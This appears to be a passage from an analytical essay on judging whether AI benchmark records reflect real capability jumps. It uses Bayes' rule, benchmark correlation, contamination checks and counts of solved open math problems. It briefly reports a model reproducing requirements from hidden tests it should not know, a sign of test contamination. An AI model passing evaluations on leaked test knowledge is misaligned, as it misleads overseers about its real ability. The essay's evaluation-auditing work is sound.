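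Agents can also reveal knowledge of hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 requires a four-part harmony but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Vocal ranges are textbook material, so this match alone is weak evidence. But an automatic judge found similar matches on 34 of 66 tasks for this model and on 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

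Faulty tasks can make contamination easier to spot. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of training leaks and flawed tests (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). It audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. A score far above 84% would be a warning sign, since the model would have to match requirements that the tasks don't state.

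### Other benchmarks, outside evaluators and rival labs

A retest on one benchmark shows only whether the gain holds for that kind of task. A real rise in general ability should also appear on unrelated benchmarks. If the errors of k benchmarks have a correlation of r, together they are worth only

k/(1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. Five benchmarks with r = 0.5 are worth 1.7, and five with r = 0.1 are worth 3.6. Five coding benchmarks that reward the same training may therefore add little to one. The analyst should leave out the benchmark on which the record first attracted attention, since people noticed it because the score was high.

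When an outside evaluator tests models with a fixed budget, the lab can't choose the settings. In Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, each model gets up to 20 hours per task and five runs. Luck still affects the scores because the benchmark has only 34 tasks. The standard error of a single run could be as high as 8.6 points, and the extra runs remove only part of it. Evaluators also change their methods. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a major upgrade to its agent software in February 2026, so comparing scores from before and after that date requires rerunning the older model.

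The slowest check is to see whether later models from other labs also reach the new level, as they did after o1's ECI record. If they do, luck is an unlikely explanation, but contamination is still possible because several labs may have trained on the same leaked tasks.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines such evidence. The odds of a jump are the probability of a jump divided by the probability of no jump, and each independent piece of evidence multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

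final odds = prior odds × ratio for the record × ratio for the retest.

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there was a jump, divided by its probability if there was none. Suppose the old trend predicts 80% on a 500-task benchmark and a new model scores 86%. The standard error is 1.8 points. We can borrow a prior of 2% from the estimate that about one improvement in 50 is more than ten times as large as recent ones, so the prior odds are 1 to 49. Suppose also that a jump, if there was one, is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 10 points.

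Without a jump, the 86% is the best of m equal attempts, and the probability density of a best score x points above the trend is m × F(x)^(m−1) × f(x). With a jump of unknown size, the density is close to one tenth per point for any plausible m. For a high score, the ratio is therefore about

1/(10 × m × f(x)).

With ten times as many attempts, the record is about a tenth as convincing. The lab then runs the winning model once on 500 new tasks of equal difficulty, and the model scores 84%.

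| Attempts | Ratio for the record | Chance of a jump | Expected retest if there was a jump | Ratio for a retest of 84% | Final chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 70% | 85.9% | 6.2 | 94% |
| 10 | 11.7 | 19% | 83.2% | 9.6 | 70% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 2% | 81.6% | 5.0 | 11% |

With 100 attempts, the record is almost no evidence of a jump, because luck alone would often produce it. The retest is most informative with 10 attempts, where 84% is close to the score expected after a jump. If the single-attempt model had scored only 81% on the retest, the chance of a jump would have fallen from 70% to 22%.

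Outsiders usually don't know how many attempts the lab made. Suppose that, before seeing the score, they consider 1, 10 and 100 equally likely. After the record, the chance of a jump is 6%. Simply averaging the probabilities for the three cases would give 31%, which is too high because a score of 86% is itself evidence of many attempts, so the case of 100 attempts should get more weight. After the retest, the chance of a jump rises to 31%. With a prior of 10% instead of 2%, it would be 71%, so two careful analysts could still disagree.

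Running a longer retest resolves the question better than arguing about the number of attempts. On 2,000 new tasks, the standard error is 0.9 points. If the model scored 84%, the chance of a jump would be 99%, even for an analyst who kept the 2% prior and ignored the original record.

These figures don't account for uncertainty in the trend or for contamination. Each further check would add another ratio, but multiplying the ratios is correct only if the checks' errors are independent.

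### The count of open mathematics problems

Evidence from outside benchmarks avoids some of these difficulties. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, examined the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most and found that AI or people had resolved 32 in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

The simplest explanation to test is a lucky streak at a constant rate. In a Poisson model, solutions arrive independently at a fixed average rate, and the probability of exactly k solutions when λ are expected is

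e^(−λ) × λ^k/k!.

Even if every year were as good as the earlier record year, λ would be 2 for six months, and the probability of 32 or more solutions would be about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. The long-run average was below one a year, so the true probability is far smaller. Allowing for the selection of the most striking six months in the series would not make the model plausible.

One new method can solve several problems, so solutions may not be independent. But even if they always came in groups of four, and two groups were expected in six months (four times the record pace), the probability of eight groups would be only 0.1%.

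The counting method could also exaggerate the change. If the ranking uses recent papers, solving a problem can raise its rank because more papers then discuss it. A problem may also be recorded as solved years after its solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website on Paul Erdős's problems changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. Solutions to problems as famous as the top 100 are much less likely to be overlooked.

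A constant rate described some earlier data fairly well. *Q* (2026), a survey of discovery rates, gives 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025 to problems on the mathematician Ben Green's list of about 100, or just under two a year.

More effort is a stronger alternative explanation than luck for an apparent capability jump. If each attempt has the same small chance of success, the expected share of problems solved is 1 − exp(−cN), where N is the number of attempts and c is a constant. Raising the share from 2% to 32% in six months would take 19 times as many attempts. Starting from the long-run average instead of 2%, it would take more than 80 times as many.

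The number of mathematicians did not grow like that, but the number of AI attempts could have. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failures cost the same, the whole search cost $0.4 million to $4 million. *Q* also suggests that differences in spending may explain why AI has sped up some fields more than others. In its August data, reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply, while the chess program Stockfish was still improving at its usual pace.

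As with benchmark records, the number of failures matters when judging the success rate. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 6% of those attempted. An earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed 1% to 5% at most for earlier results by OpenAI's Astra. These figures cover different sets of problems, so they can't show a trend.

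However, a correct proof is just as valid if it took 1,000 attempts to find, whereas the best of 1,000 noisy scores overstates a model's ability. Open problems also have no known solutions that could leak into the training data, except ones that researchers have overlooked. Extra attempts can therefore explain how often AI solves these problems, but not why it can solve them at all. They became useful only once models had some chance of success, and that chance is part of a model's ability.

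The count still can't show that ability jumped. A proof either succeeds or fails, so steady improvement could make many problems solvable at about the same time. To separate ability from effort, a lab could give an older model the same problems and the same computing budget. If the older model solved almost as many, most of the rise would have come from effort.
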